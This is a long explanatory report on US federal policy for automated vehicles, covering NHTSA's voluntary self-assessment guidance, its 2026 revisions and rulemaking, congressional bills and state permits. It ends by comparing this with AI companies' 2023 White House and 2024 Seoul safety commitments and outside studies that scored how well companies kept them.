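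The department announced *Automated Vehicles 4.0* in January 2020. It was mostly a survey of 38 federal bodies with some interest in the technology, including their research and investments. The *Automated Vehicles Comprehensive Plan* appeared on January 11, 2021, nine days before President Biden's inauguration. It set three goals for the department: increase collaboration and transparency, update regulations, and prepare the transport system for automation. Neither document added anything for developers to do about their self-assessments.

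### The Biden years and the 2025 framework

The Biden administration changed the emphasis of federal policy without revising the 2017 guidance. Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg published general principles for innovation in January 2022, including support for workers, but the department did not issue a fifth version of its automated vehicle guidance. NHTSA focused on collecting information, first through the crash-reporting order and then through the AV STEP proposal.

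NHTSA kept the voluntary scheme running alongside its crash-reporting order. Its request to renew the paperwork approval for the self-assessment is dated May 28, 2021, a month before it issued the order. The renewal changed the estimates of how many companies would respond and how long they would take, but not the questions.

NHTSA invited comments on the next renewal in October 2024, under Biden, and published its replies in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) on February 20, a month after Trump returned to office. NHTSA confirmed in the notice that the components of the guidance had not changed since 2017. In *Supporting Statements Part A VSSA*, filed that month, the agency explained that any change to the self-assessment would require revising the 2017 guidance, and that revisions were "not underway".

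On April 24, 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced the AV Framework. NHTSA lists three principles for it: prioritizing the safety of vehicles already on the road, removing unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enabling commercial deployment. The initial measures eased crash reporting and widened exemptions but did not alter the self-assessment. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, called them first steps toward "making America a more welcoming environment" for automotive technology, according to Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*.

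The text probably lasted so long because it was not binding and cost the government a few hundred dollars a year. An administration that wanted looser rules had almost nothing to gain by repealing it, and one that wanted stricter rules had better uses for its staff than rewriting a document that companies were free to ignore.

### The 2026 update

By early 2026 NHTSA was considering a revision. In February a notice in the Federal Register announced a March 10 public meeting where NHTSA would seek views on "potential future guidance". The agency had held a workshop in November 2025 on nine subjects, including encounters with emergency responders and the contents of a safety case.

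In July 2026, NHTSA opened a docket for public comments titled "Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment of Automated Driving Systems". AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026), a list kept by the association of state motor vehicle administrators, gives the docket number as NHTSA-2026-1520. NHTSA proposes to post draft chapters as it finishes them, take comments for a year and possibly longer, and then combine the chapters into one final document. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called this the first update to the federal guidance since 2017.

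NHTSA has named four priority topics: emergency responders, safety management systems, remote assistance and behavior after a crash. These topics show how far the 2017 guidance has fallen behind the industry.

- The 2017 guidance mentions emergency vehicles and police directing traffic as examples of things a system should handle. In a July 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters.
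- On remote staff, the 2017 text recommends that a dispatcher or control center, "if such an entity exists", should be able to know the system's status. Robotaxi companies now rely on such staff routinely.
- For the period after a crash, it suggests moving the car off the road. NHTSA had still not qualified that advice almost three years after the Cruise crash.
- Its section on system safety is mostly about engineering. A safety management system also covers who is responsible for safety and how managers learn of problems, which were among Uber's main failings in 2018.

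It is unclear whether NHTSA will keep the self-assessment. Neither the summary of the notice nor the agency's press release mentions it. The four topics concern how companies should design and run their services, and new advice on them could supplement or replace the existing invitation to publish. The 2017 guidance remains current until NHTSA finishes the new document. The agency's paperwork approval for the self-assessment runs to April 30, 2028.

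In February 2025 NHTSA turned down requests for crash data, mandatory publication and outside evaluation in the self-assessment, on the ground that it was not revising the guidance. The new docket removes that reason, because the agency is now revising the guidance. If the final document contains the same undemanding invitation to self-assess, NHTSA will have to defend that choice on its merits.

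NHTSA does not appear to have released a draft chapter by early December 2026. Under the notice's schedule, the comment period ends in summer 2027, so NHTSA would issue the final guidance at least nine years and nine months after the text it replaces.

NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) summarizes comments that the city transport officials filed on a separate July notice about exemptions. The officials asked for guidance on the difficulty of moving driverless cars quickly away from emergency scenes, and for clear expectations on remote assistance. AASHTO Journal reported that state transportation departments asked NHTSA to define its levels of oversight, the safety data it needs and the conditions under which a company may expand. The departments also wanted a standard format for the data companies publish.

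### Flexibility and planning

Supporters of light guidance argue that a regulator should not set rules for a technology before anyone knows what form it will take. Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who worked on Google's car project in its early years, criticized the 2016 policy and called the 2017 version a major but positive reversal. In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued more broadly with Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Adam Thierer that technology now changes faster than agencies can write formal rules, and that guidance and other informal tools let government respond without locking in a design.

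The history of car safety gives this argument some support. Carmakers sold electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, for more than a decade before NHTSA required it on all new cars. By then the agency knew what the technology could do and how to test it. A detailed federal rule for driverless cars written in 2016 might well have been based on sensors, tests or business models that companies later abandoned.

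But the argument depends on somebody revising the guidance. NHTSA showed in 2017 that it could replace a whole policy within a year, then took almost nine years to begin the next revision. The 12 elements stayed the same during that time, while crashes occurred in Tempe and San Francisco and commercial services spread to several cities. Developers got the freedom that Templeton and Hagemann wanted for them, but the public got few of the benefits of up-to-date guidance.

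Critics of guidance usually object that nobody can plan around it. A company that began preparing a 15-point letter in late 2016 found within a year that NHTSA was asking for a different document. State officials who review self-assessments before issuing permits depend on a scheme that NHTSA can rewrite at any time. In its comments, the states' association asked for "regulatory certainty" about how far NHTSA's oversight extends and what happens when federal and state conditions conflict.

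Since 2017, this objection has applied more to the rest of federal policy than to the guidance itself. NHTSA amended the crash-reporting order three times, and it proposed and withdrew AV STEP within a year and a half. Companies planning self-assessments in 2018 and in 2025 faced identical requests. But that stability was of limited use to them, because they gained no approval by meeting the requests and faced no consequences for ignoring them.

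NHTSA now attaches an "operational authorization" to an exemption, with binding conditions that the agency can change as the system develops or a safety problem appears. In its 2026 notice on exemptions, NHTSA reasoned that fixed conditions suit driverless cars poorly because their abilities change over a vehicle's life. Companies may find the new conditions harder to plan around than guidance, since NHTSA can tighten them after the cars are in service. But NHTSA can impose them only on vehicles that need an exemption.

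## Whether voluntary guidance delayed binding vehicle rules

Exemption conditions bind only the company that asked for the exemption, while a performance standard would apply to every maker of driverless cars, including those that put their software in ordinary vehicles. NHTSA began work on such a standard on March 10, 2026, eight and a half years after it published the 2017 guidance. During that period, no federal rule set how well an automated driving system (ADS) had to drive.

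The guidance may have taken the place of a binding rule because officials could point to it whenever someone asked what they were doing. The delay may also have happened because the Safety Act requires objective tests that nobody had devised, because Congress failed to pass a bill, or because the technology was too young to regulate. All four explanations could be partly true, and some fit the early years much better than the later ones.

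### The rule NHTSA has begun

NHTSA expects the work to produce one or more binding vehicle standards (FMVSS), but it planned the first formal step for October 2026. That step is an advance notice, which asks for comments before a rule is drafted. NHTSA would then have to publish a proposal, take more comments and issue a final rule. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

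NHTSA plans to test "behavioral competencies," which could include stopping for a school bus or getting through a construction zone. Each would also have a metric for predicting and tracking safety outcomes. Both examples come from recent failures by Waymo. Its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and the company recalled thousands of cars and suspended its freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed.

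Testing competencies one by one has a limitation similar to that of a human driving test. Automotive Industries noted, in an article on an industry consortium's work on competencies, that the human test covers key tasks but doesn't measure a driver's skill in every situation. An examiner can reasonably assume that a person who stops for a pedestrian at a crosswalk will also recognize one in the middle of the block. But Uber's software in Tempe did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks, so a car running it might have passed a crosswalk test and still hit Elaine Herzberg.

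The schedule is also tight. NHTSA announced its three-year research consortium, A2SCEND, in the summer of 2026. If the consortium runs its full term, it will end in mid-2029, after Morrison's deadline. NHTSA can use early results, but it may have to choose its tests before the consortium finishes.

The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda classifies the rule as "deregulatory", even though it would be the first federal requirement on how a driverless car drives. The likely reason is that a federal standard would displace state ones. The agenda entry says companies must navigate "a patchwork of State laws", and NHTSA says the consortium will inform a single national standard to replace it. State rules therefore seem to be one reason NHTSA is now writing a federal rule.

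The United States voted for the global technical regulation on ADS on June 24, 2026, but the vote didn't create binding US rules. According to a notice in the Federal Register, a country that votes in favor is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text. If it finds that it can't adopt the text, it explains why to the UN forum. For NHTSA, adoption would mean turning the requirements for safety management and a safety case into rules that fit the Safety Act.

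### Guidance "instead of mandatory requirements"

In December 2020, NHTSA came close to calling its guidance a substitute for rules. In an advance notice on a possible safety framework, NHTSA (2020) wrote that nobody yet knew which areas most needed regulation or what the right metrics and thresholds were. The department had therefore "sought to enhance safety through voluntary guidance, instead of mandatory requirements". NHTSA expected this to continue for the foreseeable future.

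In this account, the agency issued guidance because it lacked metrics, and the guidance did not cause the delay. This is somewhat credible because, in the same notice, the agency accepted that regulation would probably become necessary and asked the public to comment on several forms of it, including mandatory disclosure and a standard based on an obstacle course. An agency that wanted to use guidance as an excuse not to regulate would have had little reason to publish these alternatives.

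But the guidance did help NHTSA present its approach as working. The notice described the 23 self-assessments published by June 2020 as representing "a significant portion of the industry", though a month later 66 companies held permits to test with safety drivers in California alone.

In April 2021 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), whose members made nearly 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the country, told NHTSA that voluntary guidance had "already proven to be highly effective". It cited the nearly 30 developers that had published self-assessments and the growing number of companies joining the AV TEST Initiative. This evidence shows participation but not whether the guidance had any effect on crashes.

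In the same letter, the Alliance agreed with NHTSA that it was too soon to decide on new standards because there was no meaningful data on how mature systems performed on the road. That doesn't fit well with its other claim, because without such data the Alliance couldn't show that guidance was keeping people safe either. To get more data, the Alliance suggested a pilot program in which companies would share information in return for permission to deploy more vehicles. When NHTSA later proposed a similar program, AV STEP, the Alliance objected to the reporting burden.

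Less than three months after the Alliance's letter, NHTSA ordered companies to report their crashes, so the industry's praise for voluntary disclosure did not prevent all binding action. The order is the best evidence that NHTSA could act when it wanted to, although a reporting requirement is much easier to write than a standard for driving.

The guidance probably also contributed to the delay less directly, by leaving NHTSA short of information. A standard needs a metric and a threshold, and choosing them takes data on how systems fail and how often. In 2017 NHTSA dropped its request for wider data sharing and asked companies to describe their methods. If it had required mileage, crash reports and test results from that year on, its researchers would have had almost four more years of data by the 2021 order, though the data might not have produced a standard any sooner.

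### The demand for objective tests

Binding rules for automated driving face a real legal obstacle because courts have held that compliance with an FMVSS must be objectively measurable and the measurement repeatable by others. NHTSA explained in its 2020 notice why driving is so hard to test this way. No obstacle course could reproduce the endless variety of situations on public roads. Two systems may work in almost entirely different conditions, one on highways and the other on city streets at under 30 mph, so a test that suits the first may be meaningless for the second. A software update can also change what a car can do years after its maker certified it.

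NHTSA had also had a bad experience with an earlier standard. In the 1970s it required heavy trucks to stop in far shorter distances than existing trucks could manage, without locking their wheels. Manufacturers had to design new brakes and add antilock computers, which proved unreliable. Some trucks' brakes failed completely. A federal appeals court struck down parts of the standard in 1978, finding that it had been neither reasonable nor practicable when it took effect. NHTSA feared that a premature ADS standard could likewise measure the wrong thing or give people a false sense of security.

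These are good reasons for caution, but they don't explain the timing. In a March 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described its unfinished research on test methods, which included mixing virtual and physical objects in track tests, simulation, and independent trip recorders that could check what a vehicle did on the road. It announced the start of the performance rule the same month. NHTSA began the rule before it had solved the measurement problem, which suggests that it could have begun earlier.

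The department's 2018 policy document had already suggested testing particular behaviors by putting vehicles through "sophisticated obstacle-course-based test regimes" with unpredictable road users. Some behaviors are much easier to specify than driving as a whole. A test for school buses could fix the position of the bus, its flashing lights and the speed of the approaching car, and require the car to stop. A standard made up of a few such tests would not have covered most of driving, but it might have caught one of the failures for which Waymo has since been scrutinized.

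Until 2026, NHTSA's rulemaking on ADS mainly addressed vehicle design rather than how the ADS performed. NHTSA said in 2020 that its earlier regulatory notices had this focus, and the new rulemakings in its March 2026 report would only adapt existing standards to cars without manual controls. Developers of new vehicle designs wanted those changes, which were comparatively simple to write because the standards already existed.

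### An immature technology

NHTSA normally buys vehicles and tests them before it writes a standard. In 2020 it couldn't, because no vehicle with an ADS was on sale in the United States. One company was giving participants in its test program near Phoenix rides without a safety driver. Companies were also using many different sensors and designs, so a detailed rule could easily have favored some over others by accident.

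That is a strong argument against setting a performance standard in 2017 or 2020. It was much weaker by 2023, when Waymo and Cruise were both running driverless services in San Francisco. The public still could not buy robotaxis, but NHTSA could have arranged with their operators to test them.

Other governments adopted binding rules sooner than the United States. In 2020 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a binding regulation for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on highways at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). The European Union set approval requirements for fully driverless vehicles in 2022. Under both, officials review a manufacturer's documents and processes before the vehicle goes on sale, so regulators didn't need a complete set of pass-or-fail driving tests. Immature technology therefore explains the US delay much better when combined with the American legal system, which has no such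 approval step.

Waiting for a technology to mature can be sensible if the regulator learns something in the meantime, as NHTSA did from data on cars with electronic stability control. The self-assessments provided no comparable data, and NHTSA waited through the early years of driverless testing without regular information on how the vehicles performed.

### Bills in Congress

Congress came close to making the self-assessment mandatory before most companies had written one. On September 6, 2017, six days before NHTSA issued its guidance, the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. The bill would have given NHTSA two years to write a rule requiring companies to submit safety assessments. The Senate's version, the AV START Act, would have required a safety evaluation report.

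| Bill | What companies would have to produce | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act (2017) | A safety assessment, submitted to NHTSA | Passed the House; no Senate vote |
| AV START Act (2017) | A safety evaluation report, submitted to NHTSA | Approved by a Senate committee; no floor vote |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | A safety case | Advanced by a House subcommittee, 12–11 |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 | No major provisions on driverless cars | Approved by a House committee, 48–1 |

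Both 2017 bills combined this duty with provisions the industry wanted. They would have raised the limit on exemptions from 2,500 vehicles a year to as many as 100,000 in the House bill and 80,000 in the Senate bill. They would also have stopped states from regulating the design and performance of driverless vehicles. Several Democratic senators objected that the AV START Act would displace state rules before any federal standards existed to replace them. The Tempe crash in March 2018 made the bill harder to pass, and a last attempt to attach it to other legislation failed that December.

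If the House bill had become law in late 2017, the rule would have been due around the end of 2019, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was asking NHTSA for much the same thing. In this respect, the deadlock in Congress delayed a binding duty.

The argument over state powers has continued. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, sponsored by Representative Bob Latta of Ohio, would override state restrictions (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). It would also write SAE's automation levels into federal law for the first time (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Companies would need a safety case, but Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a hearing that the bill would not require them to submit it routinely to NHTSA or the department. Brooks called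 the safety case requirements "problematic" (Smart Cities Dive).

A safety case kept in a company's files would be a weaker check than the documents in the 2017 bills in one respect, because NHTSA would not automatically see it. After a crash, investigators could still use it to compare what the company had argued with what the car did.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) put the SELF DRIVE Act and the broader Motor Vehicle Modernization Act before the same subcommittee on February 10, 2026. The subcommittee split 12–11 on the SELF DRIVE Act, while the full committee later approved the broader bill 48–1, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. These votes show how much more divisive driverless cars are than other vehicle safety issues. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the broader bill had no major provisions on automated vehicles. The automated vehicle section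 of the House's highway bill dealt with commercial vehicles such as trucks. Congress was still negotiating its transportation legislation in mid-September, according to *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (Wilson, 2026).

But deadlock in Congress doesn't explain the missing performance standard. The agenda entry for NHTSA's new rule cites only powers the agency already has and lists no legal deadline. NHTSA didn't need a new law to begin the rule in 2026 and wouldn't have needed one in 2018. Congress could have made a difference by setting a deadline, as it later did for automatic braking.

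### States that made binding rules anyway

The 2017 guidance urged states not to write its contents into law. According to NHTSA, the department also strongly encouraged them to "allow NHTSA alone to regulate the safety and performance aspects" of the technology. At the time, NHTSA had no standard for ADS performance and was not preparing a rule.

Some states had already acted. California passed a law on automated vehicles in 2012, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had required permits for testing since September 2014. Vincent (2021) described state rules as a "patchwork" filling the void in federal regulation of the automated "driver".

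The federal change weakened one of California's proposals. In March 2017 the DMV proposed that companies applying to test or deploy driverless cars give it a copy of the safety assessment letter they had sent to NHTSA. NHTSA abandoned the letter in September, and the DMV revised its proposal the next month. Under the final rules, which took effect in April 2018, a company had to provide a safety assessment only if it had already made one public.

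The episode is the clearest case of the voluntary scheme weakening a binding rule, because California's DMV had planned to rely on a federal letter that then became optional. NHTSA was not solely responsible, since California could have replaced the letter with its own list of questions.

The rest of California's rules were binding, and the state did not wait for federal standards before adopting them. Companies had to carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent bond, report collisions, and give the police a plan for dealing with a driverless car. The most powerful part was the permit, which the DMV could suspend, as it did with Cruise's in 2023. Where permit officials read the voluntary self-assessments, those documents also gained some influence through these binding systems.

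A 2017 Texas law let driverless cars operate without a special permit and barred cities from regulating them. In 2025, when several companies were preparing or running services there, the state passed a law requiring commercial operators of driverless vehicles to get authorization. Even a permissive state was evidently unwilling to rely on voluntary measures indefinitely, despite the federal guidance.

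State rules can be binding without objective tests, because a permit official may use judgment and ask for more information. But a permit protects people only in the state that issues it, and the 50 states can't all employ specialists in driving software.

### How a threat of regulation affects voluntary action

Economists have studied when companies will act voluntarily to avoid a rule. In 1998, Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modeled a regulator and a polluter bargaining over a voluntary agreement when both know the legislature might pass a law. The same reasoning applies to vehicle safety.

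Suppose a binding rule would cost a company *K*, and the chance of such a rule without an agreement is *p*. If an agreement is certain to prevent the rule, the company should accept any voluntary measure that costs no more than *pK*. If *K* is $10 million, that limit is $5 million when *p* is 50% and $100,000 when *p* is 1%. The regulator's position also weakens as *p* falls, because it has less to gain by refusing a poor offer. Segerson and Miceli found that a voluntary agreement can produce more or less protection than legislation would, depending on the strength of the threat and which side has more bargaining power.

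With *K* still at $10 million, even a 0.7% threat of regulation (*p*) would justify spending roughly $70,000 on a self-assessment. We can therefore infer almost nothing about whether companies feared regulation from their willingness to write one. NHTSA had also reduced *p* in 2017, when it gave up the possibility of making disclosure mandatory.

Each developer also has a reason to leave self-assessment to the others, because one company's self-assessment hardly changes the chance of a rule for the whole industry. Most developers had still published nothing in 2024. None of them faced a penalty, and no federal performance rule was in preparation until 2026.

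In a model by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000), companies act first, and citizens then decide whether to spend money and effort organizing to demand a rule. Suppose a rule is worth 10 to citizens and organizing costs them 6, leaving a net gain of 4. If companies voluntarily provide improvements worth slightly more than 4, the additional gain from a rule falls below 6 and citizens stop campaigning. Citizens end up slightly better off than if they had campaigned and won. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that toxic emissions in the United States fell faster in states with more members of environmental groups, which is consistent with companies responding to the threat of regulation.

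On this account, heading off a rule isn't necessarily bad for the public, as long as people can see what they get instead. In the example, citizens know that the voluntary improvement is worth 4, but someone who reads a self-assessment can't tell whether the company has done work worth 4 or none at all. If a convincing self-assessment persuaded people to stop campaigning for a rule, they could end up with neither the rule nor any voluntary improvement.

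There is little sign that self-assessments delayed binding vehicle rules. Few people read them, groups such as Consumer Watchdog called them marketing, and the NTSB kept asking for a mandatory version. The scheme was probably too weak to satisfy its critics. It looks more like a result of the weak threat of regulation than a cause of it, although officials and carmakers found it convenient to cite.

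### The automatic braking pledge

A different voluntary program from the same period probably did replace a rule for a time, but the public still benefited measurably. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) to make automatic emergency braking standard on virtually all their lighter passenger vehicles from September 2022. The system brakes when the driver doesn't react to an obstacle ahead.

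The pledge set a minimum performance level and a deadline. The brakes had to cut a car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two IIHS tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. The companies reported each year what share of their new vehicles had the system, and NHTSA and IIHS published the results by company, so anyone could see which companies were behind. IIHS could also buy a car and test its brakes.

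Four companies had met the target by the 2019 report and ten by the 2020 report. In December 2023, IIHS announced that all 20 companies had equipped at least 95% of the light vehicles they made in the year beginning September 2022. A company could have ignored the pledge without breaking the law, but it would have been listed by name alongside competitors that had kept it.

NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the pledge would make automatic emergency braking standard by 2022, three years sooner than a formal rule would. IIHS calculated that those three years would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. These figures depend on what NHTSA would otherwise have done. Two months before the companies made their pledge, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, had petitioned for a binding rule. NHTSA denied the petition in January 2017, citing the pledge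 among its reasons.

In November 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to write the rule. The agency issued it in April 2024 and gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply, well after 2025. NHTSA may have been too optimistic about how quickly it could regulate, but the voluntary pledge also made a rule much less urgent.

The binding standard requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark, neither of which the pledge required. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule. In 2026 the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act included a provision to extend automatic braking protections to cyclists and motorcyclists, according to Consumer Reports.

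The public therefore got basic automatic braking in nearly every new car about seven years before the mandate's deadline, but may have waited longer for a better version. That may well have been a good trade, since even basic systems prevent many rear-end crashes. The self-assessments gave the public no comparable benefit to offset the wait for a rule.

Automatic braking was an easier subject for a pledge than automated driving. Carmakers already sold it, IIHS already had a test for it, and the companies only had to fit it to more cars. No such test of overall driving ability existed in 2017, but NHTSA could still have asked developers for measurable data, such as miles driven, crashes per million miles and the share of test cars with two operators, and published each company's figures every year.

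## The 2023 and 2024 AI commitments and how far companies kept them

The automatic braking pledge set a performance level and a deadline, and two outside bodies published each carmaker's progress every year. The safety promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 included no figures or dates, and the White House set up no system for tracking whether companies kept them. Further promises, signed at the Seoul summit in 2024, set a deadline only for publishing a document. Researchers outside government have therefore done most of the checking on whether companies kept their promises, usually using what the companies chose to publish.

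### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI did not sign.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any released by then, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's most advanced existing model. Under either wording, a company could release a model slightly weaker than its best without the commitments applying to it. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

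Some of the promises called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without the public knowing.

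The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 signatories.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts probe models for dangerous behavior | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
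| Model weight security | Protect the weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy of the model | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | Help people recognize AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish each model's abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study bias, privacy and safety, and protect children | 55% |
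| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change, and public education about AI | 35% |

### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on words from the White House text. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, which made 480 decisions. They used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

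The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last at 13%.

A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not prove that the company broke its promise. Companies may have good reasons to withhold details, particularly about security, since describing how they protect their models could help someone steal them. Yet at least one company had published enough to score on each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

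One of those indicators is based on the White House text's call for "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". The researchers gave Anthropic zero on it because the company's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, described access management tools but did not specifically state that they restricted access to the weights. The zero reflects what the policy stated and does not establish whether Anthropic restricted access in practice. Anthropic scored on the other two security indicators because the same policy described cybersecurity measures for the weights and mentioned a program for detecting insider threats. Its total for the commitment was two out of three, or 67%.

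Anthropic received a zero even though it may well have restricted access to its weights all along. A company that let every employee download its weights would have received the same score. One more sentence in Anthropic's policy would have earned the point, although nobody would have checked whether it was true.

The study gives the average score for model weight security as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The figures differ because Palantir is counted as scoring zero in the abstract but has all three points in the detailed table. The overall average of 53% includes those three points, so 22.9% is the figure consistent with it. Model weight security has the lowest of the eight averages with either figure.

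The high score for watermarking comes partly from points given by default. Half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks. Those 32 points also raise the overall result. The companies received 256 of 480 possible points, or about 53%. Without the default points, they would have received 224 of 448, or exactly 50%.

### Whether the promises changed anything

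The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better. Some later signatories barely develop their own models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership itself counted toward the score on two of the information-sharing indicators, but this accounts for at most about 7 percentage points of the 33-point difference.

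The study has no baseline from before July 2023, so it can't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but they had commercial reasons to do so anyway. None scored any points for helping citizens understand the technology. NHTSA had a similar problem with the vehicle self-assessments, which it concluded mostly summarized records that companies already kept.

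Vague wording also made it easy for companies to claim they had kept their commitments. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding outsiders who found security flaws, but it didn't specify that the program covered its AI systems. Meta argued that publishing material about its models counted as sharing information, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. They recommended that future commitments define what counts as completion and require companies to report on their actions, perhaps after six months.

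### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, companies made more specific promises at the AI summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, groups these promises under three outcomes: managing risk, being accountable for doing so, and being open about it.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explained how the company would keep risks below them and what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. Companies also agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments and academics played in assessing the risks. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive business secrets.

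Companies chose their own thresholds. The arrangement resembles self-certification for cars, except that an AI company also writes the standard.

The 16 original signatories were a more international group than the White House's. They included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China, as well as xAI. The British government added more organizations to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025. Four joined in all, including Nvidia, bringing the total to 20.

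The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March. That is 60% of the 20 signatories, compared with the 46% of vehicle developers that NHTSA found on its index. The comparison makes the AI companies look better than they should, because they had all promised to publish, whereas NHTSA had only invited developers to.

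Several of the 12 published their frameworks in the last week before the summit. xAI's was a draft that applied to future models. The company missed its own three-month target for replacing the draft and published a final version in August 2025. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the signatories missing from METR's count. Some of the missing companies may have had little to put in a framework. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed.

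### Scores for the frameworks and the companies

In late 2025, the number of companies with a published framework was still 12. That year, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored only 52%. Most companies set no numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, and most did not specify a capability level at which they would pause development.

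These scores measure the documents against an ideal, and a company could run a careful safety program without describing it in those terms. But the missing pause conditions matter more than a low score for style or detail, because the Seoul commitments included explaining what a company would do when a model crossed a threshold.

The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, is broader. For the December 2025 edition, the institute gathered public information on eight companies across 35 indicators, sent them a survey, and asked a panel of independent experts to grade them from A to F. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got grades in the D range. The institute favors strict limits on advanced AI and chose what to measure, so the order of the companies is probably more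 reliable than their grades. That order broadly matches the White House scores.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of general openness, including about training data and computing power. Two of the researchers behind the White House study, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, also work on the index. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the 2025 edition used harder indicators and added several companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM does not build the most capable models, so its high score shows that general openness has little to do with frontier safety.

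### Models released before their safety reports

The White House signatories promised to publish reports for all new significant models within scope, including the safety evaluations they had conducted. Failures to keep this promise are easier to identify than failures to keep most of the others, because model release dates are public.

Google publicly released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it labeled experimental on March 25, 2025. About three weeks later, it published the model card, a short document on the model's abilities and tests. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises, according to TIME. Google said it was keeping them.

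OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and told TechCrunch that it did not need one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This fit the White House text, which covered only models more powerful than the company's best existing model, but under that text the company itself decided whether the commitment applied. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later, though it had never signed the White House commitments.

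A late report still has some value, for instance to businesses deciding whether to adopt the model, but it can't inform decisions about the release.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company couldn't provide enough assurance about the risks.

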